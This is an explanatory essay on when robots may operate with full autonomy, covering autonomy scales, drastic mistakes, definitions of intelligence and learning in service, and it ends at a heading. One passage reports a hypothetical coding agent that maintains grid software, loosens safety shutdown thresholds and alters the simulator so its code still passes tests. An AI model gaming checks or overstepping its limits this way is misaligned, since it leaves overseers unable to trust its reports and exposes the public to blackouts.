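# When to trust a robot with full autonomy, and what intelligence means for that decision

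## What full autonomy means for a robot

A robot is fully autonomous when it works with no human controlling it, supervising it or standing by to take over. Few robots that could do serious harm work this way. Usually somebody starts the machine, watches it and steps in when it gets stuck, and in many factories a fence keeps everyone else out of its reach. As robots move into streets, warehouses and hospitals, the people responsible for those places have to decide whether a machine that could injure someone or wreck equipment may work without anyone watching it or ready to step in.

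According to one argument, a robot may operate with full autonomy only if it is intelligent in the sense that it learns from experience and does not make drastic mistakes. Different authors hold different premises of this argument, and they use its central words, especially "autonomy", in different ways.

### Automation, autonomy and a hospital robot

Automation is an older and broader idea than autonomy. In its simplest form, a machine repeats a fixed sequence of movements. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines automation as any reduction of human involvement in a task, and notes that engineers often achieve it by arranging the surroundings so that nothing unexpected happens. A welding robot on a car line corrects its motion using sensor feedback, but its designers anticipated the variations it would meet and built in the responses.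 The book defines autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and pursue objectives without direct outside guidance, in surroundings that nobody has prepared in advance.

A wheeled robot that carries medicines and blood samples between a hospital's pharmacy and its wards can be automated or autonomous. The automated version follows a magnetic strip in the floor, halts at marked points and stops if its bumper touches anything. If a bed is parked across the strip, the delivery stops until a porter moves the bed. With the autonomous version, a pharmacist names a ward and the robot finds its own way there with cameras and a laser scanner. When it detects the bed, it chooses whether to wait, edge past or take another lift. It chooses under uncertainty, because the bed may move in ten seconds or stay all afternoon, and a patient may be about to step out from behind it.

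A robot's *policy* is the rule that maps what it senses to what it does. A policy π gives an action *a* = π(*o*) for every observation *o*. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but in recent robots much of it comes from training on data. Gammelli and colleagues describe the vision-language-action model, which combines inputs such as camera images and instructions with the generation of movement, and blurs the old boundaries between perceiving, planning and controlling. Nobody can read such a model line by line to learn what the robot will do beside a parked bed, so testers have to run it to find out.

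The *operator* is the person who commands, supervises or can take over from the robot. For the delivery robot, this could be the pharmacist who sends it off or a technician who watches a screen and has a stop button. The *operating domain* is the set of tasks, places and conditions in which the robot has permission to work. The delivery robot might be allowed to carry loads under 30 kilograms on four named storeys when the floors are dry and the lifts are working, but never inside an operating theatre.

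### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have tried since the 1970s to grade how much a machine does by itself. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, published the best-known early scale in 1978. It has ten levels. At the first, the human makes every decision. At the fifth, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the human vetoes the action in time. At the tenth, it does the whole job and need not inform anyone.

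A system with a human *in* the loop needs a person's approval to act, while one with a human *on* the loop acts unless a person vetoes it. *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) illustrates the difference with weapons. The Patriot antimissile system selects a target by rules that humans have set, then holds fire until an operator confirms. The Phalanx naval gun searches for, tracks and engages incoming missiles by itself while a supervisor sits by an abort button. Nahavandi would call an on-the-loop system fully autonomous if its supervisor lets it finish the task alone. On the stricter usage, a fully autonomous system has no supervisor ready to abort, and removing that supervisor is the step that needs a decision.

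SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no driver in the conditions it was designed for, and a level 5 car could drive wherever a person could.

In *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Gyagenda and Roth (2023) doubt that such scales are useful to someone who has to approve a robot. They point out that an SAE level does not distinguish a good vehicle from a poor one at the same level. They also describe a comparison in which researchers applied ten autonomy frameworks to six unmanned aircraft. Only four frameworks could classify all six, and only one did so unambiguously. Even that one did not distinguish an aircraft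 with unsupervised capabilities from one that a pilot flew entirely by remote control.

California's motor vehicle department tried measuring autonomy by the disengagement rate instead of by level. The disengagement rate is a form of intervention rate, which is how often a human has to correct or take over from the machine. Gyagenda and Roth object that a company can lower its rate by choosing easy routes, quiet hours and good weather, without improving the car.

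A single level of autonomy may not describe a whole robot. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) discusses a US Defense Science Board task force's finding that levels of autonomy had been an unproductive guide to development. A mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each can divide the work differently between human and computer. The delivery robot, for example, steers itself down a corridor, needs a nurse's badge before its drug drawer will open, and waits for a technician when a lift jams. The scales are still useful for specifying who is expected to act when something goes wrong, and this can be written down for each function.

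### Two senses of full autonomy

Throughout the literature, definitions of full autonomy differ over whether a robot must work only under set conditions or everywhere, which is also the difference between SAE's levels 4 and 5. Ezenkwu and Starkey (2019), in *Machine Autonomy*, quote the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which calls a system fully autonomous if it achieves its goal "within a defined scope" without human intervention while adapting to conditions. A robot vacuum cleaner may qualify by that standard. Ezenkwu and Starkey think the standard is far too low and would reserve the term for a machine that could learn to behave sensibly in an unknown domain, given suitable sensors and actuators but no change to its algorithm. As evidence that one learning procedure might be enough for this, they cite an experiment in which researchers rerouted a ferret's visual input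 to its auditory pathway and the auditory cortex learned to process it.

Bradshaw and colleagues object to any such unrestricted sense of autonomy because no entity, including a person, can perform competently in every task and situation. Conversely, even a thermostat looks autonomous if the task is narrow enough, though a household thermostat would do badly as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Schraagen (2024) later named this idea "bounded autonomy", by analogy with Herbert Simon's idea that human rationality is always bounded.

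The objection holds against unrestricted full autonomy, but a hospital can accept that because its delivery robot doesn't need to be able to fly a helicopter. A robot can still be fully autonomous within a stated operating domain. But if anything can count as autonomous in a narrow enough domain, calling a robot "fully autonomous" isn't praise until someone states the domain, and permission to operate autonomously is almost meaningless without one.

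Ezenkwu and Starkey are still partly right, because a domain description can list floors, loads and lighting but not every situation that will arise. The robot could meet a burst pipe, a fire drill or a toddler asleep on the linen inside its permitted area on a permitted day. Bradshaw and colleagues warn of software that performs very well within its envelope of competence and fails badly when the context shifts. Whoever approves the robot therefore needs to know how it behaves near the edge of its domain and whether it can detect that it has left the domain.

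Bradshaw and colleagues also worry that planners will assume a fully autonomous robot needs no people. They accept that minimising human involvement makes sense for some jobs in industrial manufacturing. But in the most challenging deployments up to 2013, including planetary rovers, underwater vehicles and disaster inspection robots, people held crucial roles that went beyond making up for what the machines lacked.

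### Trust, trustworthiness and permission

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the robot. Nahavandi describes trust as the operator's willingness to rely on what an autonomous system does, and expects it to vary with age, culture and past experience. For Nahavandi, trustworthiness depends on competence, which testers can measure by putting the robot through different scenarios and comparing the results with what they expected.

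How much people trust a robot can easily differ from how trustworthy it is. A nurse who has seen the delivery robot pass many times may stop looking up when it approaches, although nobody has tested it with a child running towards it. A porter it once bumped may still refuse to use it long after engineers have repaired the fault. Nahavandi would let supervisors relax their constraints on a robot as their confidence grows, provided that the relaxation matches its verified trustworthiness, so familiarity alone would not be enough.

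There is a similar distinction between what a robot can do and what it may do. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Neither guarantees the other. They call it over-trust when a robot has more freedom than its capability supports, and under-reliance when a capable robot has too little freedom. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which had capabilities for autonomous action that the agency did not fully use. Because so much would have been lost if a rover failed, a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. NASA's caution is easy to defend even though it counts as under-reliance, because nobody can go to Mars to right a toppled rover.

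Engineers can measure what a robot is capable of, but someone has to give it permission to act. Bradshaw and colleagues insist that only people can give that permission, because only people bear responsibility for the consequences. A hospital that lets its robot roam unattended is accepting a risk on behalf of its patients, not establishing a fact about the robot.

### Drastic mistakes

The risk that matters most here is a *drastic mistake*, an error whose harm cannot be undone, such as a serious injury or the loss of the robot itself. Learning theorists call this a catastrophe. The delivery robot would make a drastic mistake if it knocked down a frail patient who then broke a hip, or if it rolled off the top of a staircase. Arriving late, scraping a wall or taking linen to the wrong ward would not count, because someone can fix those errors within the hour.

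An error is drastic if its consequences in the circumstances are severe, even if the movement itself is trivial. A swerve of twenty centimetres is harmless in an empty corridor but disastrous beside a stairwell. Dropping a tray of towels wastes a minute, but dropping a biopsy sample that a surgeon cannot take again does far more harm. Drastic errors therefore cannot be defined by a list of forbidden motions. Counting errors does not identify them either, because a robot that errs daily may never err drastically, while one that errs once a year may kill somebody.

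One common protection is a *safe fallback*, a simple action, such as stopping or withdrawing, that the robot takes when it cannot continue safely. It works only where stopping is safe, as it is in most corridors but not in the path of a resuscitation team.

### Robots at work in late 2026

Driverless taxis have gone furthest toward full autonomy. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was operating in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Data from California regulators show 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company also keeps changing its operating domain. In late October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles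 of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf relays a report that Waymo's driverless fleet will grow from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, and notes that the expansion also calls for teleoperators, staff who assist the cars remotely. If those staff are standing by to take over, even the largest driverless service is not fully autonomous under the strict definition.

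Hospitals have used wheeled delivery robots for years, in corridors that are far more orderly than a street. Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Guyot's *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that Volvo has begun training humanoids from the company Hexagon at its Belgian plant and wants them in production by mid-2027. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years, but the number depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

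*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026. The model had already controlled Apollo 2 humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers with a 96% success rate. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes this work as a proof of concept.

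The 96% success rate on working car lines is an achievement, but it doesn't settle whether the robot should be allowed full autonomy. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line. Both 24 successes in 25 attempts and 960 in 1,000 give 96%, but the smaller sample is compatible with a true rate near 80%. The figure also covers only one task. In laboratory tests, the same model succeeded 93% of the time at closing a toolbox, 75% at taking down a hanging cup and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

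Safety around people is a separate matter. In July, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that DeepMind's reasoning model for robots could spot a person nearby and stop until the area was clear. Stopping is a safe fallback, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes it as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

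A success rate, however precise, doesn't measure how much harm the failures do. If successes do no harm, the expected harm per attempt is (1 − *p*) × *h*, where *p* is the success rate and *h* is the average harm of a failure. With a 96% success rate, Waymo would have failed on about 61,000 of its September rides in California. The rate would be the same whether those failures were late pick-ups or fatal crashes.

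Suppose two hospital robots each attempt 1,000 deliveries a week and fail 40 times. One stops and calls a porter all 40 times, while the other does so 39 times and knocks down a patient once. Both have a success rate of 96%, but only the second has made a drastic mistake. The first does not yet qualify for full autonomy either, because a porter still has to come 40 times a week.

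## Choosing a definition of intelligence that counts drastic mistakes

A hospital that compares robots by success rate alone may choose the more dangerous one. Suppose it is deciding whether to approve two delivery robots. Robot A completes 99.9% of its jobs and does irreparable harm in the remaining 1 in 1,000. Robot B completes 95% of its jobs, does irreparable harm in 1 in 1,000,000, and in the rest stops safely and calls a porter.

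| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 99.9% | 95% |
| Safe stops | none | just under 5% |
| Irreparable harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of 1,000 jobs without harm | about 37% | about 99.9% |
| Average value of a job, if a harm costs 1,000 | −0.001 | 0.949 |

If each job has a chance *q* of causing harm and the jobs are independent, the chance of finishing *n* jobs without harm is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For 1,000 jobs, that is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, for A and 0.999999^1,000, or about 99.9%, for B.

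The last row of the table gives the average value per job when a completed job counts as 1, a safe stop as 0 and a harm as −1,000. A averages 0.999 − (0.001 × 1,000) = −0.001, so its harms slightly outweigh its deliveries. B averages 0.95 − (0.000001 × 1,000) = 0.949.

The average depends heavily on the penalty for a harm. The two robots have the same average when the penalty is about 49 jobs. At a penalty of 30 jobs, A averages 0.969 and B 0.950, so A looks like the better purchase, although it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 jobs without harming anyone.

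An average per job also assumes that the robot stays in service after each job. If the first harm ends its service, because it has fallen down a staircase or the hospital has withdrawn it, A will complete about 632 of its first 1,000 jobs on average and B about 950. B is then better on completed jobs too, even if injuries are given no weight.

Even B would not be safe enough for every use. At B's rate of harm, Waymo's driverless rides in California would have led to one or two irreparable harms in September 2026 alone.

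### Definitions based on success

In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, Albus (1991) defines intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment. An action is appropriate if it raises the probability of success, and success means achieving subgoals that serve the system's ultimate goal. Albus wanted a definition broad enough to cover a thermostat, a spot-welding robot and Einstein. A machine's designers, programmers and operators usually set its ultimate goal and criteria for success.

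If the hospital counts a job as successful when the load arrives, A is the more intelligent robot by Albus's definition. If it counts a job as successful when nobody suffers irreparable harm, B is more intelligent, with a 99.9999% probability of success against A's 99.9%. The definition therefore accounts for drastic mistakes only if somebody includes them in the criteria for success. Even then, a single probability of success gives every failure the same weight.

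More recent work leaves the same choice open. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) treats the measure of performance as part of a system's specification. For a self-driving car, this measure could be travel time or a combination of factors that includes safety.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to remove that dependence on one task. They reviewed informal definitions from psychology and concluded that intelligence is how well an agent can achieve goals across many kinds of environment. Their formula for it is:

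Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, which for a robot means its policy, and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence". Each μ is an environment that returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. The sum covers E, the set of all environments that a computer can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the weight of that environment.

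Rewards in this scheme range from 0 to 1. Suppose an environment gives 0.001 for each of 1,000 deliveries and 0 for any other outcome. A safe stop and a fatal collision both score 0, so A totals 0.999 and B 0.95. If a collision ends the run, A loses the rewards for its later deliveries and falls behind B. But an injury that doesn't interrupt the work lowers A's total only by the 0.001 for one missed delivery.

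A scale that gave 0 for a harm, almost full marks for a safe stop and full marks for a delivery would fix this environment by putting B first. The set E contains environments with rewards like these, but also environments that reward recklessness.

The weights also mean that a robot's behavior in a hospital ward would hardly affect its score. A ward takes far more bits to describe than a simple game, and an environment that needs 20 extra bits counts about a millionth as much. Legg and Hutter chose the weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for it. A person approving a robot has a more practical reason to reject Occam's razor, because the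 places where robots can injure people are complicated.

Legg and Hutter also give an example in which the intelligent choice is fatal. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learned to answer "Yes", but this time the questioner responds by shooting the player. A player who had missed the pattern might have survived by answering "No". Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the action most likely to succeed given what one knows, even if it turns out badly.

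That is a fair way to judge a mind, since nobody can blame the player for not foreseeing the gun. It is less suitable for approving a robot, because a patient whose hip the robot breaks is hurt just as badly even if the robot's choice was reasonable given the information it had.

Nobody could use the formula as an approval test anyway, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave a practical test, perhaps based on a sample of environments, to later work.

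### Definitions based on learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes intelligence from skill. A chess program may play brilliantly because its programmers gave it the necessary knowledge or enormous amounts of practice. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes roughly this amount to the score:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

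Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while training. Generalisation difficulty is high when the final test requires behaviour quite different from what was enough in training. The full formula takes the expected value of this quantity over possible courses of training, multiplies it by the value of the task, and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

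*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) praises this approach for shifting attention from the results of training to the process. It compares this to how schools call children gifted for learning fast rather than for knowing a lot. But the results also matter when deciding whether to approve a robot, because they determine who gets hurt.

Chollet defines skill as an average score over all possible evaluations. If the score counts completed deliveries and the task requires at least 99%, the learning system that produced A has solved the task, and the one that produced B gets no credit for it. Chollet notes that one could use the median or the minimum instead of the average. Neither would help much here. In a typical batch of 100 jobs neither robot harms anyone, so the median doesn't reflect the harm. The minimum is equally bad for both robots because both can harm someone, even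 though A does so 1,000 times as often.

Chollet mentions "risk efficiency" for settings where gaining experience is dangerous. A designer might prefer safer training even if it takes longer or uses more data. Chollet leaves risk efficiency out of the formula, partly because using information efficiently often reduces risk as well. A robot that learns to pass a wheelchair in 50 attempts has fewer chances to hit one than a robot that needs 5,000. But Chollet concedes that the behaviour that teaches fastest may be the most dangerous. For example, a robot might learn the width of a gap fastest by driving into it.

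*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies another gap in Chollet's definition, which leaves open whether performing tasks on request is enough for intelligence or whether a system must also set its own goals. The paper also warns that Chollet's benchmark, a set of abstract grid puzzles called ARC, may measure aptitude for such puzzles instead of general intelligence. A high score would be weak evidence of how the robot would behave beside a staircase.

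*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources, which comes closer to a robot's working conditions. Under this definition, an intelligent system has limited processing power and must respond in time to new tasks of any kind, at any moment. A delivery robot is in this position when two trolleys and a visitor converge on it and it cannot work through every possibility before it has to brake.

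But Wang calls a system adaptive if it adjusts to its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Suppose the delivery robot learns over 200 quiet nights that it can take a corner fast, and on the next night it hits a patient there. By Wang's definition, the robot behaved intelligently. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at the task a slightly larger role.

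Thórisson (2020) amends the definition in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, arguing that an intelligent system must be able to adapt within whatever constraints it or someone else chooses to add. This brings the definition closer to the hospital's concern. One example is "doing the dishes without breaking them", and the hospital could likewise ask for deliveries without injuries. But the other example is doing the dishes before noon, and the definition gives no reason to treat a broken dish as worse than a missed deadline. It also sets no standard for how reliably the system must respect a constraint.

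### Measuring autonomy directly

In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, Antsaklis (2020) measures autonomy itself and avoids defining intelligence. A system is autonomous with respect to a set of goals G under a set of uncertainties U if it can achieve every goal in G under every uncertainty in U without outside intervention. Its level of autonomy is the measure of G multiplied by the measure of U. A cruise control that holds a car's speed on steep hills is more autonomous than one that holds it only on gentle slopes, because it achieves the same goal under more uncertainty.

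Antsaklis allows goals to include probabilities, so the hospital could count drastic mistakes directly by making one goal "no irreparable harm in at least 999,999 jobs out of 1,000,000". An autonomous system must achieve every goal in the set, so A would fail no matter how many loads it delivered.

B would pass the test for harm but might fail the one for intervention, because a porter may have to rescue it about 50 times in 1,000 jobs. It would pass both only if the hospital accepted 95% as the delivery goal and let B return to its dock unaided after a stop.

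When deciding whether to approve a robot, a hospital will find the list of goals and uncertainties more useful than their product. The robot's level of autonomy rises if it takes on laundry and laboratory samples as well as medicines, whether or not any of its goals concerns injury.

### The two-part definition

All these definitions can accommodate drastic mistakes if someone puts them into the goals, rewards or constraints, but none of them requires it. The argument that only an intelligent robot may have full autonomy needs a definition that does. For this purpose, a robot is intelligent if it meets two conditions within its operating domain:

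- **Learning:** the robot's performance at its permitted tasks improves with experience.
- **Harm limit:** the robot's chance of making a drastic mistake stays below a limit that someone has set in advance, including while it is learning.

The learning condition follows the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of machine learning, which Molina uses. In that definition, an agent learns if its measured performance on a class of tasks improves with experience. Thórisson's constraints are the closest equivalent to the harm limit among the definitions above.

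In its simplest form, the second condition is that the robot "does not make drastic mistakes". No robot or person could meet this literally because, as Wang points out, a system with limited knowledge can never be certain that the future will resemble the past. The condition therefore has to limit the probability of a drastic mistake, and the limit has to reflect how many jobs the robot will do. The condition also has to cover harm that the robot could not have foreseen, because the person approving the robot is responsible for that harm too.

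A robot must meet both the learning condition and the harm limit. If robot B measures its performance by completed deliveries, it could learn to raise its rate from 95% to 99.9% by no longer stopping when it is unsure. It would then behave like robot A, meeting the learning condition but breaking the harm limit. Applying the limit during learning is difficult, though *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that learns under irreparable risks by consulting a human mentor.

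If a robot's score subtracts a fixed number of jobs for each harm, enough extra deliveries can always offset another injury, which is why A came out ahead when a harm counted as only 30 lost jobs. A limit on harm doesn't allow that trade-off. But a robot that never leaves its charging dock also satisfies the limit. The learning condition rules that robot out because its performance never improves, but a hospital would also want a minimum completion rate.

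### Is this intelligence or just safety?

One objection is that the harm limit has nothing to do with intelligence. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, uses "safety" to mean avoiding catastrophic outcomes and satisfying hard constraints, which is nearly what the harm limit requires. In ordinary speech, too, people can call harmful behavior intelligent. Albus lists aggression, predation and deception among the things that animals can do intelligently.

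*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) goes further and argues that catastrophe comes from competence. It imagines a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its designers reward it for reducing outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would probably never have got a code change accepted.

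*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a nearly opposite view. It attributes mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so it treats making systems more capable as a major part of reducing the risk.

The disagreement is partly about the word "mistake". The grid agent does what its reward encourages, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats misalignment, where a system pursues the wrong aims, as a separate problem from mistakes. Under the harm limit, a drastic mistake is defined by the harm it causes, so the term covers both cases. A more capable delivery robot should misjudge fewer gaps, but if its designers reward it only for speed, it may also get better at finding dangerous shortcuts.

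The claim about competence is also weaker for robots than for software. Random keystrokes rarely bring down an electricity grid, but a heavy machine moving at random beside a staircase could easily kill someone. Because robots can do drastic harm through clumsiness as well as skill, intelligence in the usual sense reduces the risk of clumsy accidents but may increase the risk of harm that takes skill.

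The objection is therefore right about ordinary usage, but Wang's distinction between dictionary and working definitions partly answers it. A dictionary definition records how people use a word, while a working definition fixes its meaning for a particular purpose. Wang judges working definitions by four standards borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The two-part definition does poorly on similarity because it would not count a brilliant but ruthless burglar as intelligent. It does better on fruitfulness because a hospital can use it to decide what to measure.

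This defence makes part of the argument true almost by definition. If "intelligent" includes keeping within the harm limit, an unsupervised robot must be intelligent in that respect, because hardly anyone would give full autonomy to a robot they expected to cause too much irreparable harm. The disputed part of the argument is the learning condition, and calling both conditions "intelligence" doesn't support it.

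### Whose losses count as drastic

Another objection is that "drastic" has no fixed meaning, because the same mistake can harm people differently. NIST's 2000 white paper *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy* adopts Albus's definition and includes a comment from a contributor, L. Fogel, who argued that any measure of performance reflects the point of view of some person or group. Fogel concluded that there can be no absolute metric, because a task may be worth a great deal to one person and little to another.

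The choice between the two robots can depend on who values the injury. Suppose the hospital's insurance covers most claims, so that an injury costs the hospital about as much as 30 deliveries are worth. Counting only its own costs, the hospital should choose A. A patient who uses the corridor would consider a broken hip far worse than losing 49 deliveries, the break-even point, and choose B. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. Fogel wanted the worth of a performance to include its costs, but Fogel's list covers only developing, testing, buying, installing, operating and removing the machine, and leaves out injuries to passers-by.

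The test of irreversibility also does not settle which mistakes are drastic. A broken cup is as irreversible as a broken hip, but nobody would withdraw a robot for breaking a cup. Somebody has to judge how severe a loss must be to count as drastic, and opinions will differ most about property. Losing one robot could close a small clinic's delivery service but would barely affect a company with thousands.

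This makes the harm limit depend on a choice, but not an arbitrary one. Almost everyone agrees that a death or a disabling injury is drastic, whoever suffers it. For other losses, the people responsible can state before testing which ones count, and whose, and set separate limits for injury and equipment damage. If the robot's owner makes that list alone, the owner's losses will probably dominate it. Patients, staff and visitors bear much of the risk, so they have a strong claim to a say in it.

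### Simple machines that work alone

The strongest counterexample to the argument is a machine that is safe and autonomous but not intelligent. Antsaklis describes the driverless trains between airport terminals. They move on fixed rails, with reasonable guarantees that nobody will cross in front of them, and the main uncertainty is how many passengers get on and off. Such a train could stay well within a strict harm limit without learning anything. Antsaklis considers intelligence only one way to achieve autonomy.

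Interconnects' *Can robots be autonomous and unintelligent?* quotes the chief executive of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, as saying "Autonomy is not intelligence." It also describes a video of a dead fish swimming upstream. The fish's body shape alone propels it through the current, but a design like that usually works for only one task. NIST's white paper similarly says that a machine's control system has less to do if engineers build enough past experience into the machine's body. An airport train's track reduces the work of the train's control system in the same way.

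Redefining "intelligent" or "autonomous" could save the argument, but it would not help an airport manager, who can see that the train runs all day without a driver. Albus would call the train intelligent, since even a thermostat meets his definition, but he also says that a system need not learn to be intelligent. Ezenkwu and Starkey would deny that the train is autonomous, because they list learning among the attributes every autonomous system must have, along with perception, actuation, decision-making and awareness of context.

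The counterexample therefore shows that a fully autonomous robot need not be intelligent in the two-part sense. Wang suggests that a narrower claim might hold in some environments. Fixed behaviour is usually simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a nearly static environment, and neither works in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence has the advantage where conditions change, but slowly enough for past experience to remain useful. A hospital corridor fits that description better than an airport track does, because beds, building work and visitors keep changing what the robot meets.

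## Deciding whether the robot must keep learning in service

A hospital corridor changes slowly enough for past experience to stay useful, but that doesn't settle who should do the learning, or when. The delivery robot could do all its learning before release. Its developer could study its mistakes and send it new software. Or the robot could change its own behaviour while it works, which is *learning in service*. The argument that full autonomy requires learning in service runs as follows:

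1. The world will present the robot with situations that its designers did not foresee.
2. A fully autonomous robot has no human at hand to deal with them.
3. The robot must therefore learn from what happens to it.

Selfridge and Franklin said in 1990 that a responsible robot must learn. Ezenkwu and Starkey, who make learning a condition of autonomy, imagine a robot that earns rewards for avoiding obstacles. An object falls across its only route, and the robot must push it aside to reach its goal. Its designers never rewarded pushing, so it has no reason to try. Sirko Straube and Frank Kirchner (2024), of the German research centre DFKI, say that weaknesses in robustness, adapting to context, and learning from errors and their causes limit robot autonomy in everyday life. Robots without these capabilities, they say, can do only specific tasks or must work with major limitations.

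The robots that DFKI sent into lava caves on Tenerife mapped the caves and planned their own movements, but still needed help when something blocked the way back or a sensor failed. Some hazards also depend on the robot. In *Don't Fool Me Twice*, Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) point out that a wet floor endangers a wheeled robot but not a flying one, and that one wheeled robot may skid on it differently from another.

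The third step doesn't follow from the other two. They show that the robot must cope alone with surprises, but learning changes what it does only after a surprise. Suppose a delivery robot will meet an unfamiliar hazard 50 times, with a 1 in 100 chance of a drastic mistake each time. If it never learns, the expected number of drastic mistakes is 0.5. If it learns perfectly from the first encounter, the number falls to 0.01. Learning removes 98% of the risk but doesn't make the first encounter any safer, because that depends entirely on what the robot could already do.

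### What robots have gained from experience

Experience can improve a robot a great deal. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model on its own attempts at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct the robot. A second network learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. Engineers then retrain the vision-language-action model with a label on each action that shows whether it turned out better than predicted. When the robot goes back to work, they set the label to "positive", and the model produces actions like those that turned out better than predicted.

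On espresso and varied laundry, adding the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The method could also remove a particular fault. A policy that had often folded a T-shirt with the collar down succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

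Box assembly slowed after the first round of training before its throughput doubled in the second, so a hospital that installed each new version immediately would sometimes install a worse one.

These results also provide little evidence about drastic mistakes, because the reward subtracts one point for each step and a large fixed amount for any failed attempt. The penalty is the same for spilling hot coffee as for running out of time, which caused most of the failures in box assembly. The total number of failures could therefore halve without dangerous failures becoming less common.

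Ravie and colleagues worked on a robot that learns to avoid hazards. It measures how far it has strayed from its planned path, or how uncertain its position estimate is. When the measurement passes a threshold, the robot sends camera images and a description of the disturbance to a vision-language model, which identifies a likely cause, such as a fan. The robot stores the cause in a "danger library", estimates how far its effect reaches, and plans around similar objects from then on.

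The test used a simulated drone in a warehouse with fans, vents and open windows. The drone survived 81.8% of trials, compared with 40.9% for a planner that considered only obstacle shapes and 59.1% for one that asked a model to predict hazards in advance. The experiment was small, and although the paper gives 25 trials, the percentages match 18, 9 and 13 survivals out of 22. Asking the model after the event also produced fewer false alarms. In a 40-second episode with one real cause, asking in advance produced 30 to 40 suspected causes.

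In a test on a real wheeled robot, plain sheets hung in a corridor disrupted its camera-based position tracking. The danger library cut the average time the robot spent with a poor position estimate from 8.3 seconds to 3.7. But the method works only when the cameras can see what caused the disturbance, and it relies on one answer from the model each time. If that answer identifies the wrong object, the robot will avoid something harmless and run into the real hazard again.

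The robots in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) learned from actual collisions. One swung the rear of its base into a cabinet while turning, and afterwards checked every base movement against the area the base would sweep. Another drove its elbow into a camera and then kept to more natural arm postures. These lessons were useful, and denting a cabinet was a minor mistake. If the robot had hit a patient instead, it would have learned the same lesson from a very serious one.

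### A frozen policy may already know enough

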